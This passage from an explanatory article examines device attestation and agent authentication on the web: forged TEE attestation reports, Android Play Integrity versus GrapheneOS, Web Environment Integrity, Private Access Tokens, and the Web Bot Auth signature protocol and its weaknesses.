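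gives the same answer whether the signature came from inside the chip or from a laptop with a copy of the key. The verifier's random number doesn't help, because the forger can sign that too. A thousand unprotected machines could each send a valid report, with a different random number and whatever measurements the seller expects. With the key that Chuang and colleagues extracted, a forger can also certify new attestation keys, so the machines needn't even use the same one.

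A verifier could notice that all these reports lead back to a single chip, because the certificates on AMD's and Intel's servers identify the chip. A chip that seems to be in seventy-five places at once should arouse suspicion. But this works only if the verifier keeps records and sees enough of the reports. If it only checks the certificate chain up to the manufacturer's root, it will accept them all. Records wouldn't help much with Android's shared factory keys, since tens of thousands of legitimate phones use the same key.

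A forged attestation report goes to one relying party, and nobody else normally sees it, so the manufacturer may not hear about a stolen key until the thief makes a mistake or a researcher publishes the discovery. Website owners have a better chance of finding a false certificate, because browsers require certificates to be publicly logged.

### "Out of scope"

The chip makers mostly responded to the physical attacks by pointing to limits they had already published. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives a similar answer about another physical attack.

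Their position is consistent and, for some customers, reasonable. If the ticket seller's main worry is a hacker taking over the hypervisor, the attacks on memory modules change little. Large cloud companies guard their buildings well, as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) acknowledges. A dishonest employee would have to open a server and install a device, which is riskier than typing a command.

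But confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the cloud company, whose technicians can open the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering during delivery and access compelled by the police or a government as other ways an attacker could get physical access. A DDRop attacker needs only one brief visit to the server and can do the rest in software. A customer who has to trust the cloud company with physical access therefore has less protection than the phrase "even from the cloud provider" suggests.

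The seller also can't tell from the report whether the server is in a secure building. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out that a report looks the same whether the server is in a large data centre or a garage. Flashbots develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, and Chuang and colleagues had used its BuilderNet system to demonstrate TEE.fail. Flashbots objected that the researchers had attacked a laboratory copy and that its live systems restrict what operators can do, to avoid such attacks. That's a fair correction, but it means BuilderNet's safety depends on choosing and restricting its operators as well as on attestation.

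Patches work better against faults in firmware. AMD has fixed several with updates that raise the version number, so verifiers can refuse machines without the fix. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors, so it can't fix that part of the chip this way. An update also can't make a leaked AMD root seed secret again.

The remaining option is to revoke the compromised key, but somebody first has to find out which one it is. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's support forum, Elod asked what a customer should do after a key leaks and how long verifiers take to reject it. Both questions are worth settling before an attack. If the manufacturer knows only that thieves could have taken keys from any chip in a generation, it can either keep accepting all of those chips or reject them all and cut off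 every honest owner. Browser makers faced much the same choice with DigiNotar, but its customers could switch to other CAs, whereas the owner of a rejected chip has to buy a new server.

Users of some projects now accept a report only if they can confirm that the machine is in a secure data centre, or if its processor is on a list of known ones. Birkholz and colleagues had anticipated the second approach, noting that a verifier may want to trust only specific devices because physical possession makes attacks possible. Both approaches should stop a stranger from tampering with a machine's hardware and having its reports accepted. But they again require people to vouch for machines, since somebody has to confirm where the machine is or compile the list. WireTap likewise advises networks not to let arbitrary machines join as trusted members. Under that policy, an honest hobbyist with a server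 at home would be refused even with a valid attestation.

### A genuine device under a script's control

Even a perfect attestation doesn't show who is using the device. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network. The company wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A manufacturer's endorsement helps establish that a device is genuine, but the relying party needs other information to decide whether to give it access.

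The ticket seller would have the same problem if it accepted orders only from its own app on attested phones. The phone can prove that it started an approved operating system and that the seller's app created the key. This proof doesn't cover the taps on the screen. The software and the proof are genuine whether the taps come from a fan, a hired worker or a script that controls the phone through a cable.

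Attestation would still raise a broker's costs, because each new identity would require another phone instead of another email address. How much this matters depends on what the broker can earn. Suppose a broker buys seventy-five used phones at an invented price of $50 each, and uses each phone to buy the limit of six tickets to each of twenty concerts. The phones cost $3,750 in total, which adds about 42 cents to the cost of each of the 9,000 tickets.

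## Who controls device attestation, and why the web resisted it

If the ticket seller accepted orders only from attested phones, Apple and Google would decide which phones its customers could use. Browser makers have similar power over websites' certificates, but they are usually separate companies from the CAs they judge. On Android, Google holds the root key, decides which phones qualify, publishes the list of revoked keys and runs a checking service that many apps rely on. Apple has similar control over attestation on iPhones.

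### Google as its own root program

A company that wants to become a CA can apply to Mozilla and argue its case in public. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* describes no equivalent process for Android. Google instructs developers to trust two root keys, both its own. A phone maker that doesn't ship Google's apps may set up its own root, but Google isn't aware of any that has.

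A certificate under Google's roots means that a key sits in hardware "that Google believes to be secure". Google can discover that it was wrong by analysing attestations in use, finding leaked keys on social media or receiving researchers' reports. Its guide describes no outside audit and no public log of attestation certificates. A log would probably catch fewer errors here than it does on the web, where the ticket seller can recognise a false certificate for tickets.example by the name on it. A forged attestation may describe a phone that doesn't exist, in which case there is no owner to report it.

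Google usually revokes leaked keys within several days, and anyone can download its list of revoked keys. It may wait longer if it can securely give the affected phones new keys, and it considers how many phones a revocation would affect. Google may therefore be more patient with a popular model, as browser makers are with the largest CAs. The guide describes no way for a phone maker or owner to appeal if they think Google has made a mistake. A developer could stop trusting Google's roots, but would then have no way to check most Android phones.

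Google also sets the timetable for replacing a root. It told developers to add a new one by January 2026. The new root came into use in February, and phones that receive their keys over the internet were due to rely on it alone by 10 April. An app whose developer missed the notice would have started rejecting genuine phones.

### A shared list for security keys

Login hardware has a more open arrangement. A USB security key can attest to its model when someone registers it with a website. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body whose members include Apple, Google and Microsoft, publishes the FIDO Metadata Service, a signed file that anyone can download. For each model, the file contains the attestation roots and dated status reports. The reports show whether the Alliance has certified the model and at what security level. They can also list problems such as a leaked attestation key or a way for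 attackers to bypass the fingerprint check. For the higher levels, a laboratory accredited by the Alliance must examine the product.

A website can therefore get many makers' roots from one place, along with an assessment that doesn't come only from the maker. The site can still accept an unlisted model or refuse a certified one. But makers write the descriptions of their own products, and the Alliance certifies products made by some of its own members. The file also covers models, not individual devices, so it wouldn't show how many attestations someone had forged with a stolen key.

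The ticket seller could use the file to learn how well a customer's hardware protects a login key, but not to learn anything about the app or operating system on the customer's phone.

### Android phones that Google won't approve

Many app companies use Google's Play Integrity service for device attestation. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* explains that a company can check whether a request comes from its genuine app, whether Google Play installed the app, and whether the phone is "genuine and certified". According to A-SIT Plus, which documents attestation for developers, a certified phone is one that launched with a licence to ship Google's apps and passed Google's compatibility process.

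GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android for Google's Pixel phones, has no such licence. Its users can get Play Integrity's basic verdict, which shows only that the check took place on a physical Android device, but not the two stronger verdicts that many apps require.

GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* explains how a company can check these phones using Android's key attestation directly instead. The signed certificate contains a fingerprint of the key that verified the operating system at start-up, and GrapheneOS publishes the correct fingerprints for 21 Pixel models. A match shows that the phone started a genuine copy of GrapheneOS. The project concludes that apps that refuse GrapheneOS are enforcing Google's business interests, not security.

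Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* argues that if a phone is uncertified, Google can't give any assurance about its security or rule out that it is answering on behalf of another machine. That is a good reason to be cautious about an unknown phone, but a weak reason to refuse one whose hardware has identified its operating system. In a thread quoted in Wexler's *Apple and Google are bringing hardware attestation to the web*, GrapheneOS also complained that Google accepts phones that have had no security patches for ten years. Google's strongest verdict does require a recent update on newer versions of Android, but an app that accepts the middle verdict will also accept badly outdated phones. GrapheneOS seems largely right on this point, because certification is partly a commercial status and apps are treating it as a measure of security.

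GrapheneOS's own remedy would make each app company run a small root program, choosing which operating systems to accept and adding fingerprints whenever a new phone comes out. According to PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026), GrapheneOS doesn't think asking every app for permission is the right fix. But it also rejects Unified Attestation, a European alternative to Google's Play Integrity, as no better.

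People notice the policy when an app stops working. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) reports that GrapheneOS users could no longer control their cars through Volkswagen's app. Volkswagen's support staff replied that the app relied on "certified Android standards". The Android app for the EU's digital identity wallet also enforces Play Integrity, and in February 2025 users asked its developers to remove the requirement. The EU's age-verification app drew similar criticism that July.

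Regulators have so far done little. A GrapheneOS user complained to the European Commission team that enforces the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. In its reply, posted under the title *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*, the team promised to take the complaint into account and said it was ready to act where necessary, but did not commit to anything specific. GrapheneOS says it has raised Play Integrity with the Commission several times and achieved nothing. Germany's interior ministry, the BMI, at least acknowledges in its wallet guidance that developers could use key attestation to support phones without Google's services.

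### Web Environment Integrity

In spring 2023, Google engineers proposed bringing this kind of check to websites. Wiser, Benko and colleagues (2023), in *Web Environment Integrity Explainer*, named Play Integrity and Apple's App Attest as their inspirations. On the ticket seller's website, the system would have worked like this:

1. The page asks the browser for an attestation tied to one particular request, such as an order for two seats.
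2. The browser passes a hash of the request to an attester, normally part of the operating system.
3. The attester signs a token that contains the hash, the attester's name and a verdict on whether it considers the device trustworthy.
4. The page sends the token to the seller's server, which checks the signature and decides whether to trust the verdict.

Wiser and colleagues hadn't decided whether the token should also name the browser or help websites limit requests from a single device. They ruled out any permanent device number. Wiser (2023) presented the plan to Chromium's developers in *Intent to Prototype*. He hoped it would, among other things, stop fake users from beating real ones to concert tickets.

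The most detailed objection came from Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web*, by a former Mozilla engineer. If the token covers only the device, a broker can use one genuine phone to produce attestations for many bots. A limit per device would force the broker to buy more phones, but it wouldn't address some of Google's examples, such as preventing cheating in browser games, because a cheater can run cheating software on a genuine device. The attestation would also have to cover the browser, including its settings and extensions, and a website would then accept only a few unmodified browsers.

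Wiser and colleagues had promised that extensions would keep working and that modified browsers could still request attestations. Educated Guesswork replied that relying on an attestation from a modified browser would defeat the purpose of attestation. The essay's larger concern was that, once the technology existed, websites funded by advertising would have a strong financial reason to demand browsers without ad blockers.

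Mozilla opposed the proposal as contrary to its principles for the web. Looking back in June 2026, Mozilla argued that it would have taken control from people by letting the attester choose acceptable devices and operating systems, and letting each website choose acceptable browsers. A new browser would have had almost no chance, because it wouldn't have been on websites' lists. In Wiser's thread, Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, urged his former colleagues to retract the plan. He thought it would hurt people who depend on accessibility tools, and that it would achieve little because an attacker can cheaply hire people with legitimate browsers.

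Google's engineers had foreseen that websites might shut people out, and were considering a safeguard called a holdback. For a small share of device-website pairs, the system would withhold the attestation for a long period, as if the device didn't support it. A website that refused unattested visitors would then also turn away some people whose devices did support attestation.

Take 1,000 visits, of which 900 come from people with attestable devices and 100 from bots without attestations. If the system withholds 5% of attestations, the website receives

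100 + 0.05 × 900 = 145

unattested visits, 45 of them from people. Most shops wouldn't want to reject 45 customers to stop 100 bots, and would probably set a puzzle instead. But a ticket seller with a sold-out concert could turn away 45 fans and still sell every seat, so the holdback would have deterred it least.

A holdback would also have made the signal less useful. Wiser acknowledged that bots could hide among the people whose attestations the system withheld, and that anti-fraud companies had already told Google the signal would help them less. Rick Byers, another Chromium developer, suggested starting with a large holdback and shrinking it if no harm appeared. He also asked what would happen to someone who wanted to build a new browser. Wiser gave no firm answer, saying only that holdbacks might be necessary.

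On 2 November 2023, Wiser announced that Google had dropped the proposal and would remove its code from Chromium. Google's *Increasing trust for embedded media* (2023) described a much narrower replacement, a planned trial for web pages displayed inside Android apps. A streaming company whose video appeared in another company's app could check that app and the device. The response would contain no user or device identifiers, and Google said it had no plans to extend the system beyond embedded media.

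### Apple's Private Access Tokens

Apple had already brought device attestation to the web in 2022, with far less protest. Its Private Access Tokens let an iPhone show a website that it has passed a check, usually so the visitor doesn't have to solve a puzzle. *Private Access Tokens* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2021), a draft by engineers from Apple, Google, Fastly and Cloudflare, sets out the idea. It divides the work among four parties so that only the visitor's own device knows both who the visitor is and which website they are visiting. The draft calls the attester a "mediator".

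| Party | Example | Knows the visitor's identity? | Knows which website? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | The fan's iPhone | Yes | Yes |
| Attester | Apple | Yes | No |
| Issuer | Cloudflare or Fastly | No | Yes |
| Website | The ticket seller | No | Yes |

When the ticket seller's website asks for a token, the iPhone sends a request to the attester. The attester checks the device and forwards the request to the issuer without revealing whose it is. The issuer signs the request, and the iPhone turns the result into a single-use token.

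The signature is blind, meaning that the issuer signs the token without seeing it. In the RSA signature system, the issuer has a public key (*N*, *e*) and a private number *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original, counting modulo *N*. To get a signature on a token *t*, the iPhone picks a random number *r* and sends

*b* = *t* · *r*^*e* mod *N*.

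The issuer signs *b*:

*b*^*d* = *t*^*d* · *r* mod *N*.

The iPhone divides by *r*, which leaves *t*^*d*, the issuer's signature on *t*. (The full scheme hashes and pads the token first.) The seller can check the signature with the public key. Because *r* was random, the issuer can't tell which of its signing requests produced the token, even if the seller shows it the token later.

Blind signatures don't protect the visitor if the attester and the issuer collude. The attester knows which customer's phone made a request, and the issuer knows that the request was for the ticket seller. By matching their records, they could work out which websites the customer visits. Hendrickson and colleagues therefore assume that the attester doesn't collude with either the issuer or the website. The issuer and the website may collude, since neither knows who the visitor is.

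The draft also lets a website limit how many tokens each client can get. The attester, which knows each website only by a pseudonym, counts the tokens a client has requested for that website and passes the count to the issuer, which applies the website's limit. The ticket seller could allow each client six purchases of one seat without learning anybody's name, which comes close to what it needs. But a broker with seventy-five phones and seventy-five accounts would get seventy-five allowances. Hendrickson and colleagues accept that people can have several genuine identities, but expect the number to be small enough for the limits to be useful for some purposes.

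Mozilla opposes the tokens but concedes that honest visitors face less friction, that websites can't use the tokens to link their visits, and that Apple's experience has shown that rate limits work. Google's engineers had a different complaint when they explained why they wanted Web Environment Integrity instead. The tokens protect visitors' privacy by revealing so little that a website can't tell the attester which devices it wrongly approved or refused, which makes the attester's errors harder to find.

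Mozilla's main objection, in its June 2026 post, is that a token shows a website that the visitor's device is under its manufacturer's control. If websites came to depend on the tokens, people would need expensive hardware from "a small, hard to change set of vendors" to use the web. Apple can't simply let other parties vouch for people, because anyone could then act as both attester and issuer and track the people they vouch for. Mozilla has proposed a different system of anonymous tokens that many kinds of organisation could issue.

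This harm depends on how widely websites rely on the tokens. Daniel Shumway, another participant in the Chromium discussion, thought most websites couldn't require a feature that only Safari supported, but could if Chrome adopted it too. Alex Russell of Microsoft was less reassured, because iPhone owners spend so much online that Apple's choices matter more than its share of devices suggests. Both points help explain why Google's plan met stronger resistance than Apple's system, even though Apple's was already in use.

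### Scanning a code to prove you are human

Google has since returned to the web with a phone-based check. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) announced it in April as part of a service for telling people, bots and AI agents apart. The service grew out of reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used puzzle system, and Zhen says it protects more than 14 million domains. The check entered preview on 24 July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes*.

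When an order looks suspicious, the ticket seller's website can display a QR code for the customer to scan with a phone. The check runs in the phone's trusted execution environment, according to Google Cloud's *Select challenge types*. If the woman's agent encounters the code while buying her seat, it has to ask her to scan it. Google intends the check to bring a human into the transaction. A broker could still pay workers to scan codes with real phones, though each purchase would cost more.

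To pass the check, an Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play services, which heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* identified as a possible obstacle for people who use Android without Google's software. iPhone owners can use a small Apple app that doesn't need installing. Google's documentation doesn't mention Play Integrity, and according to Wexler the check currently works on GrapheneOS if the user installs Google Play in its restricted form. GrapheneOS is concerned that Google could later use its control of reCAPTCHA to demand an approved phone across much of the web, even from people browsing on a desktop computer.

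For now, the check is less restrictive than Web Environment Integrity might have become. Google describes the check as experimental and offers picture and audio puzzles to people who can't complete it. But bots can choose the puzzles too, and Google Cloud warns that sophisticated automation and click farms can sometimes get past them. Removing the puzzles would shut out everyone without a supported phone.

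## How agents sign their web requests

A QR code requires the woman to take part in a purchase she had handed over to her agent. With Web Bot Auth, the agent instead identifies itself by signing its requests, and the ticket seller can check the signature even if it has never dealt with the agent's operator. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adopted the draft by Meunier and Major on 1 September 2026 and may still change it.

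Site owners already search their logs for IP addresses and User-Agent headers. Meunier and Major want to give them an identifier they can search for in the same way but also verify, so that a site can tell when the same party returns.

### One signed request

Suppose the operator's website is agent.example and the agent is ordering one seat. Its request might look like this, with the long values shortened:

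```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796464800;
                 expires=1796464860;
                 keyid="q7Rk...t0A";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mX3v...Qw==:

{"event": 5521, "seats": 1}
```

Without the three signature headers, this would be an ordinary order. Here is what they contain:

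| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The address where the operator publishes its keys |
| Signature-Input | A list of what the agent signed, and on what terms |
| "@authority" | The domain the agent is contacting, tickets.example |
| "signature-agent" | The Signature-Agent header, which the agent signs so that nobody can swap in another operator's address |
| created, expires | When the signature starts and stops being valid, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here, one minute on 5 December 2026) |
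| keyid | A hash of the public key, so the seller knows which key to use |
| tag | A label that marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The name "sig1" ties the three headers together, because a request can carry several signatures.

To sign, the agent first writes out the listed parts as a short text, *m*:

```
"@authority": tickets.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agent.example"
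"@signature-params": (everything after "sig1=" in Signature-Input)
```

It then computes Sign(private key, *m*). The expiry time is part of *m*, so nobody can extend it later without breaking the signature.

The agent must sign the domain or the full address it is requesting, along with the Signature-Agent header. It can also sign the method (here POST), the path and other headers. In this example it has signed neither the path nor the order for one seat.

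### Finding the key and checking the signature

The seller's software handles the request like this:

1. It reads agent.example from the Signature-Agent header. Anyone can write that address, so the seller mustn't treat the request any differently because of it yet.
2. It looks in its cache for a key that came from agent.example and matches the keyid.
3. If it has none, it fetches the operator's key directory over HTTPS from a fixed path on agent.example. The directory is a file that lists the operator's public keys.
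4. It rebuilds *m* from the request that arrived and runs Verify(public key, *m*, signature).
5. It checks that the signature hasn't expired.

The result is "verified", "invalid" or "unverified". A request is unverified if the seller can't get the key, for example because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise treating an unverified result as one signal among several, since a failed fetch doesn't show that the sender is dishonest. If a request has no signature, the seller learns nothing about who sent it or whether the sender is a machine. The seller can refuse it and ask for a signature, but an ordinary browser couldn't supply one.

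*Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most websites using the protocol leave the checking to a proxy in front of them, run by a company such as Cloudflare. The proxy can then fetch a directory once for many sites. Sites that do their own checking let a stranger choose which address their server fetches. An attacker could point the server at a machine inside the site's own network, or at an enormous file. Meunier and Major recommend limiting the size and duration of each fetch and banning private network addresses.

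Websites identify an operator by its address rather than its key, so they still recognise it when it changes keys. The operator can publish a new key beside the old one, switch to it and later delete the old one.

### A name that rests on the web PKI

The protocol needs no new CA root. When the seller's software fetches the directory, it checks the certificate for agent.example against the CA roots it already has, as a browser would. A CA vouches that the server belongs to agent.example, and the server supplies the key. The operator needs only a domain name and a free certificate, so a hobbyist can take part as easily as a large company.

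Web Bot Auth also inherits the weaknesses of the web PKI. If a careless CA issued a false certificate for agent.example, an attacker who could divert the seller's fetch could supply a directory containing the attacker's own key. Certificate Transparency protects the seller less than it protects a Chrome user, because server software may accept a certificate without timestamps from public logs. If the operator lets its domain lapse, whoever buys it can publish new keys there and take over the old owner's reputation.

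A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the listed parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. The ticket seller learns "agent.example" but not a company's legal name or whether the woman agreed to the price. The seller can still log, slow down or block that address, as it does with IP addresses now.

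The address may not belong to the company whose agent the woman is using. Many agents work through remote browsers rented from another company, which may sign the requests. Cloudflare's remote browser automatically adds headers showing that a request came from Cloudflare, and customers can't change them. Amazon's service for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, signs with one key for the whole service, although Rijo reports that Amazon plans separate keys for its customers. Until then, a ticket seller can't use the signature to tell a shopping assistant from a scalper's tool if both run on AgentCore.

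The draft allows two signatures in this situation. The agent signs the request, and the remote browser adds a signature that also covers the agent's. The seller can then see that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but can't tell whether the agent had authorised the browser to act on its behalf.

### Copied signatures

In the example, the agent signed the seller's domain but not the order. Until the signature expires, anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to tickets.example, such as an order for six seats, and the check will succeed. HTTPS hides the request in transit, so an attacker would need access to a proxy, a server log or the machine that runs the agent. The copied signature won't work on other websites because the agent signed the domain.

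An agent can prevent this by also signing the method, the path, and a hash of the order, which it sends in another header. Meunier and Major leave all this optional. They don't require the hash because most automated requests only fetch a page, and because to compute it an agent would have to assemble the whole body of a request before sending any of it.

Someone could still resend the entire order unchanged. A website can prevent this with a nonce, a random number that the agent signs and the website accepts only once. But all the servers handling the site's traffic must then share an up-to-date record of used nonces. Meunier and Major let each site decide whether the protection is worth the extra work.

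Cloudflare doesn't check nonces, according to Rijo, and suggests that signatures expire after about a minute. The draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours. At ten requests a second, for example, someone with a copied signature could send 600 requests in a minute but 864,000 in a day. WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that the danger is greater when a request counts as a paid ad view, because a repeated request can be charged again.

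### Stolen keys

A thief who obtains the private key can sign new requests. The operator's only remedy is to remove the key from its directory and publish another. Websites keep a copy of the directory for as long as the operator permits, which is a day in Meunier and Major's example. A site that fetched the directory just before the removal would keep accepting the thief's requests for almost another day, and the protocol gives the operator no way to warn it. According to Meunier and Major, only short signature lifetimes act faster. They help against a copied signature, but not against a thief who has the key and can keep making new signatures.

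A one-day delay is still short by the standards of the web PKI, where a browser that never learns of a revocation may accept a stolen key for up to 200 days. The operator could also tell sites to keep their copies for only ten minutes. But if the directory then went offline, sites would soon be unable to verify requests from the operator's agents.

Noticing the theft is harder, because a forged request looks valid to the site that receives it, and the draft doesn't provide for a public log where the operator could look for keys or signatures it didn't create.

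If the agent runs on the woman's laptop, either the private key has to be on the laptop or the operator's servers have to sign each request. An operator that puts the same key on every customer's computer should expect somebody to extract it, as happened with Android's shared factory keys. Meunier and Major recommend a separate key pair for each automated client.

### Disposable addresses and borrowed names

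A scalper can use the protocol without stealing anything, by registering a domain, signing its requests correctly until the seller blocks that domain, and then moving to another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

Operators may publish their keys at an address other than the standard one, but the seller must ignore anything after a question mark in that address. Otherwise a scalper could turn one file into any number of identities by changing a few characters. A scalper can still create many identities by using subdomains, because each subdomain can have its own key directory. The owner of scalper.example can create a1.scalper.example, a2.scalper.example and so on for free. The seller could treat them all as one operator, but that would be unfair where a hosting company gives each of its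 customers a subdomain. It could instead limit unfamiliar addresses to a few orders until they have a good record, but that would also slow down honest newcomers.

A programming mistake on the seller's side could let the scalper use someone else's name. Suppose the seller's software stores keys by their hashes alone, without noting where each came from:

1. The scalper publishes its own key at scalper.example and sends a correctly signed request, so the seller's software fetches the key and stores it.
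2. The scalper signs a second request with the same key, but writes agent.example in the Signature-Agent header.
3. The software finds the key in its cache, the signature verifies, and the software attributes the request to agent.example.

The operator of agent.example can't detect this or stop it by changing its keys, because the seller never fetches its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require software to store each key with the address that supplied it. In step 3, the software would then not find the key under agent.example, so it would fetch the real directory and refuse to attribute the request to that operator.

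### Mutual TLS as an alternative

Agents could also prove their identity while opening the connection. On an ordinary HTTPS connection, only the website presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client presents one too and signs part of the opening exchange. That exchange includes fresh random numbers from both sides, so nobody can reuse a copied signature on another connection. The client has to sign only once per connection, whereas Web Bot Auth agents are supposed to sign each request.

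Meunier and Major put the signature in the request so that nobody has to modify their TLS software and the signature can pass through proxies. Passing through proxies matters if the ticket seller uses Cloudflare, because the agent's connection ends there and Cloudflare opens a separate one to the seller's server. With mutual TLS, the seller would have to rely on Cloudflare's report of who had connected. A signature in the headers can reach the seller, as long as Cloudflare doesn't change anything the agent signed.

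Mutual TLS would also require the seller to ask for a certificate before it has seen the request. The seller may not yet know whether the visitor is an agent or a person, and a person's browser may show a confusing prompt to choose a certificate. The seller would usually also have to decide whose client certificates to accept. Mutual TLS suits two companies that have already agreed to work together, but Web Bot Auth is easier for a public website that deals with strangers.

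### Who signs and who checks

Companies began using Web Bot Auth well before the IETF's working group adopted a draft. The main steps, mostly from Rijo's history, were:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | Cloudflare publishes its proposal |
| 1 July 2025 | Cloudflare begins accepting signatures in its programme for verified bots |
| 28 August 2025 | Cloudflare adds a category for signed agents that act for end users |
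| 23 October 2025 | The IETF approves the working group's charter |
| 4 May 2026 | Google publishes instructions for checking its agent's signatures |
| 1 September 2026 | The working group adopts Meunier and Major's draft |

On the day of Cloudflare's announcement, Meunier (2025) also told the IETF's HTTP working group about two drafts and a live demonstration. Under the IETF's schedule, the Web Bot Auth group was due to finish its main specification by April 2026, but it didn't adopt a draft until almost five months later.

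According to WorkOS, the first signed agents Cloudflare recognised were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and two remote-browser services, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Rijo reports that Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support for the protocol. In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to build payment schemes for agents based on the same protocol.

Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, but it counts an operator's traffic as verified only after the operator registers its key directory. People disagree about who should decide which signed agents are recognized.

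Google is more tentative. It added Google-Agent, the name used by agents that run on its servers, to its documentation on 20 March 2026. According to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, only some of Google-Agent's requests are signed, under the address agent.bot.goog. Search Engine Land reports that Google therefore tells site owners to keep relying on IP addresses, User-Agent headers and reverse DNS, which looks up the name registered for an IP address, and to use signatures as an additional check. A site that blocked every unsigned request made under the Google-Agent name would block some genuine ones.

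Other agents don't identify themselves at all. Arkose Labs, which sells bot detection, says Meta's personal agent Muse is one of these, but distinguishes it from malicious bots. If popular agents can work without signing their requests, other operators have less reason to sign, and websites have less reason to reward those that sign.

### The person behind the agent

The IETF working group's charter covers authenticating agents but not their end users, so the ticket seller still doesn't know who is buying the seat. The charter doesn't explain why users are left out, but privacy is a good reason. Meunier and Major warn that websites could track a person through a key tied to them, and suggest keys that represent a company, a role or a product.

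If a broker abuses a popular agent, the seller can block the operator's address, but that also turns away everyone else who uses the agent. Standards engineers are looking for a more precise method. According to Flanagan, three separate groups at the IETF's recent San Francisco meeting discussed how to identify agents, including a new one concerned with tracing whom an agent acts for.

In *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, published on 5 November 2026, Cloudflare argued that a website should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who arrives through an agent, just as if that person had come directly, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). Cloudflare also announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take the idea to standards bodies, but it hasn't named the members.

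In the meantime, Cloudflare recommends its Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account without blocking the whole agent. Cloudflare (2026) had introduced the identifier in March as a tool against account fraud. Suppose the woman has an account with the ticket seller and her agent logs in to it. Cloudflare, which filters the seller's traffic, takes the username from the login form and computes something like

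ID = H(secret for tickets.example ∥ username).

Cloudflare's use of a secret in this formula is an assumption. Without a secret, anyone who obtained an ID could hash a long list of email addresses until one matched. Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)* mentions both hashing and encryption, which suggests that Cloudflare uses one.

The ID stays the same whenever someone logs in with that username, so the seller can look at the account's activity and write a rule that blocks the account. Cloudflare says it doesn't store the username itself. The ID is different on every domain, so two websites can't use it to recognise the same customer. So far, only customers with Cloudflare's enterprise bot-management service can get the feature, and they have to switch it on.

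The operator plays no part in creating the ID, so the method also works with agents that don't sign their requests. But the ID identifies an account the seller already has on file, not a person. Cloudflare adds the ability to block that account before its requests reach the seller's server. If the seller lets people buy without logging in, there is no username to hash. Cloudflare argues that attackers find it much harder to keep creating believable accounts than to change IP addresses. That is probably less true of ticket brokers, who are used to running many accounts.

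## Who decides which agents are admitted

The ticket seller can confirm from a valid signature that a request came from agent.example, but it still has to decide whether to serve agent.example. If it doesn't want to judge every operator itself, it can rely on an admission list.

### The counterpart of the root store

An admission list does the same job as a browser's root store. A browser accepts a certificate only if

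the signatures verify **and** the root is in the root store.

A website that relies on an admission list serves an agent only if

the request's signature verifies **and** the operator is on the list.

Anyone can meet the first condition, which is to produce signatures that verify. A student can set up a CA in an afternoon, and its signatures will verify, but browsers won't accept its certificates. A hobbyist can likewise sign an agent's requests correctly and still be turned away. Entrust's signatures kept verifying after Google stopped trusting its new certificates, and agent.example's signatures would also keep verifying if someone removed it from an admission list.

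Admission lists are harder on small operators than root stores are. A root store lists CAs, and a single CA can vouch for millions of websites that the browser maker has never heard of. A hobbyist's website doesn't need a place in the root store because Let's Encrypt already has one. An admission list usually names the operators themselves, so whoever keeps it has to consider each one. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) acknowledges part of this difficulty, noting that a website owner might find the keys of well-known crawlers by hand, but not those of the next million agents.

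### Who checks whom

In the web PKI, a few browser makers check websites on behalf of their users. The job of checking agents falls to millions of individual websites, and even large ones struggle with it. Chris Needham of the BBC reported at a July 2025 meeting, recorded in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth BOF*, that bots made 23% of requests to bbc.com and that the BBC served them between 10 and 100 million pages a day. Few bots published their network addresses, and the BBC found it hard to keep up when their details changed.

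A small ticket office is even less able to keep up, so it hires a protection company to do it. Cloudflare alone sits in front of more than 20% of web domains, according to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*. A few companies again have power over which agents are admitted, but this time they work for the websites.

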